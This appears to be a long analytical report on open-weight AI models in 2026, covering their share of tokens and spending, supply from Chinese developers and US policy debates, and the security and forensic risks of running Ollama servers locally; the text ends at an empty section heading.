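Not all Chinese models are open, but the top three models (two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, plus Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash) are, and they accounted for 44% of all tokens. Many of the 80 trillion tokens outside the top nine probably went to open models too. In June, *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) put the open share at 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributes to named models. The open share in November was almost certainly above half.

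OpenRouter's investors have interests on both sides of this question. Alphabet's growth fund led its latest round, and the investment arms of Nvidia, Databricks and Snowflake joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenRouter raises $113M to bring order to enterprise AI inference routing* (2026). New Market Pitch (2026) also lists Pace Capital, which invested in Ollama's Series B. There is no sign that any of these investors influences OpenRouter's token counts.

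The bigger problem is that OpenRouter's users aren't typical. A company that wants only Claude can buy it from Anthropic, so a marketplace mostly attracts customers who compare models and prices. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) calls the sample "so skewed I'm generally reluctant to reference it".

Data from Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending, cover a more ordinary group of American businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that the most capable, or "frontier", models fell from about 53% of these companies' usage in early August to 45% by September. The rest includes cheap closed models as well as open ones, so the open share was probably well below 55%. Surveys such as Mozilla's are even less useful for estimating the open share of tokens, because they count people.

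### What the gateways miss

OpenRouter's figures leave out model developers' own services, the big cloud platforms, companies' private servers and consumer apps such as ChatGPT.

In mid-2026, Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenRouter, estimated in *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* that the marketplace was processing tokens at a rate of 1.5 quadrillion a year, equal to 15–30% of Google's volume and 20–40% of OpenAI's. Those percentages would imply that Google was processing 5 to 10 quadrillion tokens a year and OpenAI about 4 to 7.5 quadrillion.

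But the companies that host open models also report huge token counts. Fireworks (2026) said in July that it served more than 40 trillion tokens a day, or nearly 15 quadrillion a year. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* puts Together AI's traffic at 400 trillion a month, or about 5 quadrillion a year. By these figures, the two start-ups handle more tokens than Google and OpenAI combined, which is hard to believe. Either the companies count different things or Menlo's estimates are far too low.

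Fireworks's statements are hard to reconcile. It has said that customised models account for more than 95% of its traffic, which would have been at least 38 trillion tokens a day in July. In November it said customised models were serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day, and that this had more than doubled since the summer. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, reports the November figure and expects the company's total to be well above 100 trillion a day. Lambert, who collects data on the use of open models, calls all such measurements "incredibly imprecise".

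Local use is almost entirely uncounted. Tunguz, who does most of his work on local models, would barely appear in a gateway's figures. But personal computers probably don't add much to the total. Morgan says Ollama's users process "trillions of tokens per day", and OpenRouter alone now averages 30 trillion. Private servers are a bigger unknown, because a bank that runs an open model on its own processors has no reason to disclose how much it uses.

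Open models' share of all tokens depends mostly on the traffic that nobody measures. Suppose gateways and similar services carry a fifth of the world's tokens, and open models produce 70% of those. If open models produce 10% of the rest, their overall share is 22%. If they produce 30% of the rest, it is 38%.

### How much growth would it take?

The growth that open models need, relative to closed ones, depends on their current share *s* and the target share *t*:

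**relative growth = [t ÷ (1 − t)] ÷ [s ÷ (1 − s)]**

For open models to go from 20% of tokens processed to two-thirds, the ratio of open to closed tokens would have to grow eightfold, from 1:4 to 2:1. To do that within Fenton's 18 to 24 months, the ratio would have to double every six to eight months.

The best measured share at the time of his forecast was the gateway's 36% for July. The table compares that with lower starting points.

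| Open share in July 2026 | Growth needed for two-thirds | Time per doubling | Growth needed for 90% | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 times | 4–6 months | 81 times | 3–4 months |
| 20% | 8 times | 6–8 months | 36 times | 3.5–4.6 months |
| 36% | 3.6 times | 10–13 months | 16 times | 4.5–6 months |

Vercel's customers switched to open models much faster than any of these rates. Their ratio of open to closed tokens rose from about one to eight in April to more than two to one by the autumn, doubling about every five weeks. Open models passed two-thirds of tokens on Vercel's gateway within three months of Fenton's forecast.

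If the rest of the market started at 20% and shifted at a fifth of that speed, the forecast would still come true on time. But the rest of the market may behave differently. A developer on a gateway can change models by editing one line, while a person using ChatGPT can only use the models OpenAI offers, and many companies have contracts with one supplier.

### Why open models are gaining

Price is the simplest explanation, since many customers evidently accept a weaker model if it costs much less. In July, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost a sixteenth of the average price per token on Vercel's gateway and processed nearly a fifth of all its tokens. In an August post, Tunguz (2026) put the average price of the models people used on OpenRouter at about $0.50 per million tokens, one-fortieth of the $20 for Claude Fable 5. Those models scored about 23% below the best available on a standard set of tests.

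The discount is much smaller for the best open models. In July Tunguz (2026) compared prices for a mix of nine input tokens to one output token and found the median open model near the frontier only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2. Kimi K3 costs more than some closed models. Open models therefore have a price advantage mainly in simple, high-volume work such as sorting documents, which also uses a lot of tokens.

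Software can now choose a model automatically. The search company Perplexity has previewed a system that starts with a cheap open model and calls a stronger one only when it needs help, according to Recall. Databricks has added a feature to its gateway that selects a model for each coding task. If most companies worked this way, open models could produce most tokens while closed models did the hardest parts, much as Fenton describes.

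Companies also choose open models for control. A company can train an open model further on its own data, and for one narrow task the result may be faster and better than a general model. Guests on the CNBC programme argued that this was a bigger reason than cost for companies that build AI products to use open models. Fireworks's claim that 95% of its traffic comes from customised models supports this view, though Fireworks sells customisation, so its customers aren't typical.

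Morgan's view that open models became good enough for agents around January 2026 fits the data less well. In April, Vercel's customers still used open models for only 11% of their tokens, and spent almost nothing on them until July. On OpenRouter, Chinese models took the weekly lead in about the first week of May and have kept it since. Adoption may have lagged behind ability by a few months. But the biggest change in spending came with two models built for long agent tasks, GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3 in July. For difficult agent work, the turning point looks more like summer than January.

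Kimi K3 also shows how agents inflate token counts. It used about twelve times as many tokens per request as Kimi K2.5, because people gave it longer jobs. Its volume tripled between its launch week and the last week of July, and Vercel found that most of this was new work rather than work customers had moved from older Kimi models.

### How far behind are they?

The best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, by the two estimates that Mozilla published in September.

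The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. On 1 September, the best open model was five points behind the leading model. The average gap has been eight points, or about four months of progress.

Mozilla made the other estimate, using data from the evaluator METR on how long a task a model can complete half the time. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Mozilla found that open models lagged by 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead let them do tasks 1.74 times as long:

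**2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74**

Open models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, in the summer of 2027. This projection is fragile because one strong release from either side could change the trend.

In another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, closed models held the top four places on 1 September and open models held the next four. The best open model scored three points below the leader and cost 60% as much. NeuronFeed's summary of Mozilla's report gives scores of 57 for Kimi K3 and 61 for Claude Opus 5. Willison (2026), in *Oxide and Friends*, wrote in July that Kimi K3 showed open models could stand "toe-to-toe" with closed ones. These scores support his claim for many tasks, though not for the longest ones.

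Closed developers have since moved ahead again. By November the strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both newer than anything in Mozilla's comparison. Open developers have released new models too, including GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1. If the usual lag holds, an open model should match Fable 5.2 and Astra around March 2027, but closed developers will probably have better models by then.

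The gap between open and closed models has narrowed and widened before. Tunguz tracks it using Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Closed models were far ahead in 2023. Open models caught up after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and stayed close for nearly a year, until closed models pulled ahead again in 2026.

Fenton could be right even if open models don't catch up with closed ones. Mozilla says that both kinds can do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, and most office tasks are shorter than that. The two most popular models on OpenRouter are versions of DeepSeek's cheap Flash model, and together they process 38% of OpenRouter's tokens.

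### What could slow the shift?

Better closed models can bring in new customers and win back tokens. Claude Fable 5 returned to Vercel's gateway on 1 July after export controls had kept it off the market for three weeks, and quickly grew to 13.2% of all spending there. Nine in ten of the teams using it that month had never used it before. A similar revival may have begun on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November, when traffic to the three leading American models rose by almost 30% and traffic to the six Chinese ones fell by 6.7%, though one week is too short to establish a trend.

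Closed companies also sell cheap models. In July, 85% of OpenAI's growth on Vercel's gateway came from GPT-5-Nano, which costs a sixth of the gateway's average price. A customer who abandons an expensive closed model may choose another closed one. For example, Microsoft is reportedly replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own in some features of Excel and Outlook, according to Evans.

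A price war between companies that sell closed models would be more dangerous for open models, but there was little sign of one by the summer. Fortune reports that the average price American businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68. Vercel's data suggest that the average fell because customers switched to cheaper models. The average price on its gateway fell by 13.6% in July, but it would have stayed about the same if customers had kept using the same mix of models. OpenAI has room to cut its prices, however, because it has halved its inference costs, according to Tunguz.

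Customers also switch models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on Vercel's gateway had a half-life of six weeks, and that most traffic ran on models less than two months old. Google's share of the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. DeepSeek could lose its lead just as fast, and to a closed model. Its success also depends on Chinese developers continuing to release models and on governments allowing companies to use them.

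Running an open model on private servers is hard because a company needs its own processors and engineers. A company can instead pay someone else to host the model, so this difficulty limits the use of private servers more than the use of open models. Constellation Research expects large companies to adopt open models faster than they start running them on their own machines. That would support Fenton's forecast and benefit hosting companies more than makers of local software.

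In 2028, open models will probably account for two-thirds of the tokens that developers buy through gateways and hosting companies. They may well fall short of that share of all AI use, because so much of it happens in the closed companies' own apps. The overall share may be impossible to determine, since no public count covers those apps, private servers and personal computers together.

### Most tokens, most spending and most value to Ollama

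Even if open models produce most tokens, closed ones can still earn most of the money. In August, open models processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but received only 14% of the spending. The average closed token therefore cost nearly eight times as much as the average open one. If *s* is the open share of tokens and *r* is how many times more a closed token costs, then:

**open share of spending = s ÷ [s + (1 − s) × r]**

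| Price of a closed token compared with an open one | Open share of spending at two-thirds of tokens | Open share of spending at 90% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 40% | 75% |
| 5 times | 29% | 64% |
| 8 times | 20% | 53% |
| 40 times | 5% | 18% |

At August's prices, Fenton's supermajority would account for only a fifth of spending. A more extreme suggestion in the CNBC summary is that open models could produce 90% of tokens while frontier models still took 90% of the revenue. The summary also says frontier models cost three to five times as much as open ones. These statements are incompatible, because at that price difference open models would earn about two-thirds to three-quarters of the revenue. For frontier models to take 90%, their tokens would have to cost 81 times as much as open ones.

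Customers spend more on difficult work. In coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in July, but Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending. Across all kinds of work, Anthropic received 65% of the spending and processed 30% of the tokens. Open models can bring in more money if they get better at hard tasks. The developers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, accounted for over 90% of July's growth in open models' share of spending.

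Companies that sell cheap tokens don't necessarily get rich. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund (2026) estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as Chinese open models grew to more than half of its traffic. In July, Fireworks was earning $1 billion a year and handling 40 trillion tokens a day, which works out to about 7 cents per million tokens.

Ollama would benefit from widespread use of open models only if it handled a substantial share of the work in its own cloud. If its users process two trillion tokens a day, a fifth of them in Ollama's cloud, that fifth would bring in about $10 million a year at Fireworks's rate.

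Ollama's flat monthly plans further weaken the connection between token use and revenue, because a customer who moves from chatting to agents can use many more tokens and pay the same until they reach a limit. Developers of open models, such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, also compete with Ollama by selling access to their models directly. Fenton could therefore be right that open models will produce most tokens and still lose money on Ollama.

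## Who supplies the models, and could the supply be cut off?

Ollama depends on other organisations to train models and publish their parameters. Most of the models in its paid cloud come from China. The Chinese government could limit future releases, and American politicians want to restrict the use of Chinese models. Neither government can switch off a copy that a user has already downloaded.

### Where the models come from

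In October 2026 Ollama listed 17 cloud models, 10 of them from Chinese developers. By 12 November it listed at least four more, according to *ollama-cloud* (2026) from the price tracker modelcompare.dev.

| Country | Cloud models in October | Added by 12 November |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10: Moonshot (3), Z.ai (3), DeepSeek (2), MiniMax (2) | Xiaomi (2) |
| United States | 5: Nvidia (3), Google (1), OpenAI (1) | Meta (1), Reflection AI (1) |
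| France | 2: Mistral (2) | None |

If Ollama removed nothing in the meantime, its cloud had 21 models in November, of which 12 were Chinese, seven American and two French. The tracker's list is incomplete, so the true total may be higher.

The free program depends less on China. All four October cloud models that had a local version were American. Ollama's library also has many small Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen family, but losing the Chinese developers would most hurt the part of Ollama that earns money.

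Ollama tries to support important models on the day they come out, which requires help from their developers. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, most of the model's parameters were in MXFP4, a format that uses 4.25 bits per parameter. Ollama's engineers wrote new code to run this format without converting it and worked with OpenAI to check the results against OpenAI's own version, according to Ollama's *OpenAI gpt-oss* (2025). Nvidia helped make the model run faster on its gaming and workstation cards. The work gave OpenAI a quick way to reach Ollama's users and gave people another reason to buy Nvidia's cards.

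These partnerships aren't exclusive. NVIDIA recommended llama.cpp and a Microsoft program alongside Ollama for running gpt-oss. When Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, in August 2026, llama.cpp and vLLM supported it on the first day, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Early access helps Ollama keep up with its rivals but doesn't give it models they lack.

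### What a downloaded copy protects against

Users of closed models have already lost access suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality. Fable 5 was back within three weeks, but until then its customers' only option was to use another model.

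Nobody can cut off a model stored on a user's own disk. Storing a spare copy is cheap. Kimi K3's files total 1.56 TB and fit on an ordinary 2 TB drive, although running the model takes a rack of expensive processors.

Users of Ollama's cloud have no such protection. In June the cloud still offered Alibaba's qwen3-coder and a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but by October neither was listed. Anyone who had downloaded qwen3-coder could keep using it, but Gemini 3 Flash is a closed model, so its users could not download a copy.

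Even a local copy of a model becomes outdated. Developers tend to switch to newer models quickly, so a company that stopped receiving them would probably notice within months. It might also lose the legal right to use its copy commercially, even if the file still worked.

Some models are harder to replace than others. DoorDash, the American food delivery company, told congressional investigators that it could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately. One that it had built into a larger system would take about six months to replace, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

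### Licences are getting stricter

| Model | Main terms |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0, which allows any use, including commercial hosting |
| Meta's Llama 2 | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need permission |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display its name |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Hosting businesses with more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months need a separate agreement |
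| MiniMax M2.7 | Free for personal use, non-profit organisations and non-commercial research |

The newer Chinese licences are aimed at companies like Ollama. BestHub links them to cheap coding subscriptions from big Chinese cloud companies, which could sell access to an open model without paying to train it. Ollama's $20 plan is a similar product.

Kimi K3's threshold counts all revenue of a hosting company and its affiliates, not just revenue from K3. The newsletter Interconnected calls the limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Ollama would reach $20 million a year with about 83,000 subscribers on its $20 monthly plan, or fewer than 1% of its reported users. Ollama may already have an agreement with Moonshot, and presumably has one with MiniMax, since it charges customers to use M2.7.

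The clause may also keep prices up. Willison (2026) noted that when K3 came out, seven companies offered it on OpenRouter, most at about the same input price. For the older Kimi K2.6, by contrast, Ollama charges almost twice as much as its cheapest competitor. Hosts may have just copied Moonshot's price for K3, but a host that has to pay Moonshot has less room to undercut it.

A person who runs K3 at home for private use doesn't need an agreement. Under the new terms, a hosting company needs one with the Chinese supplier, and a government can block such an agreement much more easily than a free download.

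### Did Chinese developers copy American models?

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Four of them supplied all ten Chinese models in Ollama's October list.

The method is distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to another, usually stronger, model and trains its own model to give similar answers. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) calls it "a legitimate and widely used technique". Meta made Muse Glimmer by distilling one of its own larger models.

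The Chinese companies are accused of distilling other companies' models in secret and on a huge scale. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, Just Security reports. In September, the agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as CyberScoop quotes them. They also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

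China rejects the charge. Its embassy in Washington called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. The embassy did not address the fake accounts in either reply.

There is good evidence of the copying, since Anthropic can see the accounts that used its service, though it also competes with the companies it accuses. It is harder to tell how much the copying helped. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens. Large models usually train on more than ten trillion, so Claude's answers would be a tiny part of the total. But worked examples of reasoning and coding can be far more useful than ordinary web text, especially late in training.

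The next year should give a better answer. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic said in October that new defences had cut by 90–99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract. If distillation really is the core of the Chinese strategy, and other American developers also protect their models, Chinese models should start to fall further behind. Ollama would still get new models, but they would be less attractive.

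### The argument over restrictions

Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives made the fullest case for restrictions in a report published on 20 November. They compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear that models will be harder to remove because companies can adapt and rename them. Cursor's maker, for example, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and this became public only after an outside developer identified the underlying model.

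They also argue that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, and that dependence on these models would give Beijing influence over American companies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says Chinese developers run at a heavy loss with state support, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. If so, either the American or the Chinese side could cut off the supply. The think tank CNAS (2026) says widely used Chinese models could spread security flaws and the Communist Party's ideology without any order from Beijing.

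The Huawei comparison is only partly convincing, because network equipment needs its maker's updates and spare parts, while a downloaded model needs nothing from its developer. Airbnb has paid the developers of its Chinese models nothing and runs the models on servers in the United States. The committees accept that running them there greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Their concern about hidden models is more convincing, because a customer who doesn't know which model is inside a product can't judge its risks.

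The best-known argument for open models is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a public letter dated 24 July. It came out soon after Kimi K3 revived talk of a ban. Microsoft organised it, and the signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. It had 235 signatories by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Y Combinator, which owns part of Ollama, also signed.

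Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) says open-source software grew because developers anywhere could study and improve it, and argues that open models help research in the same way. It also argues that closed models aren't safe just because they are closed, since they can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, added that open models speed up innovation and strengthen cybersecurity. The president of Replit, a coding company that signed the statement, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent.

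The signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and Replit benefits from cheap models. Their point about research still holds, because outsiders can examine an open model's parameters directly, whereas the owner of a closed model decides what they may see. Restrictions would also reduce competition. A company that lost access to cheap Chinese models might have to buy from a few closed developers, which could then charge more. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, makes the same point about costs.

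But the letter is mainly about the value of open models in general. Someone could accept all of it and still want to keep Chinese models out of power stations. The strongest measures under discussion are narrower than a general ban.

| Measure | Status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry for Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai | In force | Restricts American exports to the company |
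| China FIREWALL Act | Bill introduced on 1 October | Would stop federal agencies using or buying certain Chinese models, or software built on them |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Proposed | Would stop the Defense Department using models from ten named Chinese companies, among others |
| Public disclosure | Under discussion in November | Would make companies say on their websites which Chinese models they use |
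| House chairmen's proposals | Recommended on 20 November | Would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk infrastructure, and list the models inside a product |

As of late November, no federal law or order appears to have stopped American companies from downloading Chinese models or selling access to them. According to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, officials like the idea of requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI because it would discourage that use without a new restriction. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

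The Entity List controls what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. Zhipu is on the list, and Ollama still offers three of its models. News reports tend to exaggerate what the list can do. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), for example, describes it as a way to block American access to a laboratory's technology. Financial sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July, could do more than the list because they can forbid payments, including any that hosting companies owe Moonshot for Kimi K3.

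The defence bill would be the most awkward for Ollama. All five Chinese suppliers to its cloud are among the ten named companies. The bill also covers "derivative models", including quantised copies and models made by distillation. The small Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 would probably count, even though Meta developed the original Llama. The restriction would apply directly only to the Defense Department, but its contractors might avoid Chinese models altogether to be safe.

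### Could other developers replace them?

American and French open models already compete on price. The table shows what the same coding job as before, with 10 million input tokens and half a million output tokens, would cost at Ollama's cloud prices.

| Model | Developer | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Google | $1.60 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | $1.75 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | $2.50 |
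| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | $7.85 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | $14.63 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | $16.20 |

The House chairmen say American developers don't offer the combination of price, performance and flexibility that customers want. These prices suggest that performance is the main problem. Mark McQuade, chief executive of the American developer Arcee, told Fortune that the United States had "dropped the ball on open source" and that his company was trying to catch up with Z.ai's GLM Flash, as Dina reports.

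The choice of open models improved in October, when Reflection AI released Beam, with 501 billion parameters, and Meta released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model can run on a desktop Mac with Apple's M5 Ultra chip. At 4.5 bits per parameter, it would need about 460 GB of memory, and few people own a desktop computer with that much.

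Customers also need these developers to keep publishing, and Meta shows how quickly a company can change its policy. Meta became known for open models with Llama, but kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026. By August it was publishing open models again, perhaps because businesses wanted more control and lower costs, as Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggests. Its stronger model, Muse Wonder, remains closed, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

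Google and OpenAI also keep their best models closed. Publishing smaller ones helps both companies attract developers and compete with Chinese models, but neither is likely to publish a model that would take many customers from its main business. In October, 14 months after its release, gpt-oss was still the only OpenAI model in Ollama's cloud.

Arcee and Reflection have made open models their main product, so they can't easily switch to closed ones, but they could run out of money. Arcee spent 65–70% of its capital building its models. Mistral is a useful alternative for customers who want to avoid both American and Chinese suppliers, but it too has to fund each new model from sales or investors.

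Nvidia has the most durable reason to publish open models, because it makes its money from chips and a good free model gives companies more reason to buy them. It has also invested about $800 million in Reflection, Zhou reports, and is buying the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

If the United States forced Chinese models out of commercial clouds, Ollama would have about nine of its 21 cloud models left, three of them Nvidia's. Ollama also rents computing power from Nvidia's partners, and many of its users run models on Nvidia's cards. It would depend much less on China but more on Nvidia.

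## What are the security and safety risks of running models on private machines?

Running a model locally keeps prompts away from outside companies, but other people may still be able to get them from the computer. Thousands of owners have left their Ollama servers open to the internet, and researchers have found several serious flaws in the program. Open models also carry a wider risk that no setting can remove, because their developers can't supervise or recall them.

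### What stays on the computer

Requests to Ollama's cloud and a local model's web searches both leave the machine. Iron Bank's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0* reproduces Ollama's release notes, which describe a search tool that works with local models once the user signs in.

Running a model locally leaves records on the machine. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested how much an investigator could recover from Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp. Murtuza installed August 2025 versions on clean Windows and Linux systems, gave each program the same ten prompts, shut the systems down normally and searched copies of their disks.

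LM Studio saved all ten prompts and replies, along with the times and the model used. Ollama saved a plain-text copy of every prompt typed in the terminal but did not save the replies, and its history file left out prompts sent by other programs. With llama.cpp, prompts typed as part of the launch command remained in the terminal's history, but Murtuza recovered none of those typed during a chat.

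Other files can provide some of the missing information. Ollama's log shows when it loaded a model and received requests, and may include whole conversations if the user has turned on detailed logging. LM Studio also keeps text from documents that users ask about, so a copy can remain after someone deletes the original.

The test used only ten prompts, and all three programs have changed since. The results also don't cover Ollama's own chat window, but any program that lets people reopen old chats has to store them somewhere.

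These records matter little to someone who only wants to keep prompts away from a model company, but more to an employee who gives confidential files to a local model on a work laptop, one of Murtuza's scenarios, and assumes this leaves no trace. Disk encryption protects the records if the laptop is stolen while switched off, but it won't stop an employer who can log in as administrator from reading them.

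### How a private server becomes public

By default, Ollama's server accepts requests only from its own computer. *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026) explains that owners often change this so that colleagues can share one machine with a good graphics card. The server then accepts requests from any device that can reach the computer. A home router usually blocks connections from strangers, but a rented server often has a public internet address, so anyone can connect unless a firewall prevents it.

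Ollama doesn't require a password from these visitors, so they can use the owner's models for free, delete them or add new ones. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study published in January 2026, points out that criminals could write spam and phishing messages this way while the owner pays for the electricity. No company could stop them by closing their account, because they wouldn't need one.

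The security company Cyera says in *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that Ollama accepts outside connections by default. SentinelLABS and Hartmann say it doesn't. Cyera may have meant the container version, which people often run on shared servers.

### How many servers are open?

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which scans the internet for connected devices. Over 293 days they recorded 175,108 different computers running the Ollama server in 130 countries.

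Far fewer hosts were open at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once, while 13% accounted for about 76% of all sightings. There were 7.23 million sightings, or about 24,700 a day, which would be the average number of hosts open if the scanner recorded each open host once a day.

Three other counts help check this. Cisco searched Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices, in 2025. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports its own one-day scan from that September. insecurestack repeated Cisco's search in April 2026 and reported the results in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026).

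| Source | Period | Hosts found | Hosts that answered a test prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 2025 | 1,139 | 214 |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | 21,100 | About 1,500 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 | Not reported |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | Not reported |
| Cyera | May 2026 | About 300,000 | Not reported |

insecurestack found 22 times as many hosts as Cisco and argued that better indexing by Shodan could not explain the whole increase. But Censys had already found 21,100 in September 2025, the month to which insecurestack dates Cisco's scan. Most of the apparent growth therefore probably came from better coverage. Cyera doesn't explain its much higher estimate, which may add up hosts seen over a long period, as SentinelLABS did.

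Many of the hosts appear to be honeypots, which are decoys for studying attackers. More than half of those Censys found were on one Amazon network, and most of these ran dozens of unrelated services, a common sign of a honeypot. Removing the suspicious hosts left about 10,600, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two harmless questions. Some of the others may have been too slow to answer, and a server with no working model can still accept a new one from a stranger.

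China had a little over 30% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study, and the United States and Germany were also among the leading countries (The Hacker News, 2026). In Cisco's smaller sample, the United States had the largest share, at 36.6%. By one classification, 56% of SentinelLABS's hosts were on telecom networks, which include home internet providers. The researchers couldn't classify the networks of nearly a fifth of the hosts, so warning their owners would be difficult.

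More than 48% of the hosts reported that they could use tools, such as programs that run code or read files. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk, but the figure probably overstates the danger. A model only writes a request to use a tool, and the program that called the model carries it out. A stranger who connects directly to Ollama gets the request back and can't use it to run code on the owner's computer. The danger is much greater if the owner has also exposed an agent with access to files. A scan for Ollama alone may not reveal such an agent.

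A scan cannot show whether an owner meant to share the server, or whether anyone has misused it. It also misses servers inside company networks, which may be open to every employee. Attackers are looking for targets. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* describes two campaigns, one of which sent simple questions to more than 73 AI services to find out which models they ran. Analysts thought the attackers were mainly gathering information for later attacks.

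Even 25,000 open servers would equal only about 0.3% of Ollama's 8.9 million reported monthly users. But owners usually open a server to let several people use it, so each may hold many people's data.

### The most serious flaws

In 2026 Cyera found a flaw in Ollama that it named Bleeding Llama. Anyone who could reach an Ollama server could use the flaw to copy parts of its memory, which could include other users' conversations and the keys to their accounts with other services. Coding agents put more data at risk because they send the server the files they read. People who kept the default network setting were safe from outside attackers.

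Two other flaws affected even Windows users who had never opened their server to anyone. Ollama's Windows program didn't check that an update came from Ollama, although the Mac version did. Together, the flaws could let an attacker who controlled the update install a program that ran at every login.

Hartmann warns that hotel and conference Wi-Fi would give attackers this chance. But Bartłomiej Dmitruk, whose security firm Striga found the flaws, says in Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* that someone intercepting the connection would also need a forged security certificate. An ordinary criminal on the same Wi-Fi would usually not have one.

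A later flaw in the code that reads model files could disrupt a server, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-86289*, but didn't expose data.

| Flaw | Possible effect | Affected versions | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding Llama | Theft of data from the server's memory | All before 0.17.1 | 0.17.1 |
| Two Windows updater flaws | An attacker's program runs at every login | 0.12.10 to 0.23.2, on Windows | 0.23.3 |
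| Model-file flaw | Disruption of the server | Up to 0.31.1 | 0.31.2, first as a test version |

An earlier flaw was potentially worse. Researchers at Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, found that a malicious model file could run an attacker's code on the computer, as Cyber Security News' *Ollama Vulnerabilities Let Attackers Execute Arbitrary Code* reports. People tend to think of a model as data, so they may be less careful with it than with a program from a stranger.

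By late November 2026 Ollama had reached version 0.40, so anyone who keeps it up to date has the fixes listed in the table. But some users may have fallen behind without noticing. According to the release notes for 0.17.4, version 0.17.1 would not update itself, and its users had to download Ollama again. Windows users who installed 0.17.1 to fix Bleeding Llama could therefore have stayed on a version with the updater flaws.

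### How Ollama handled the reports

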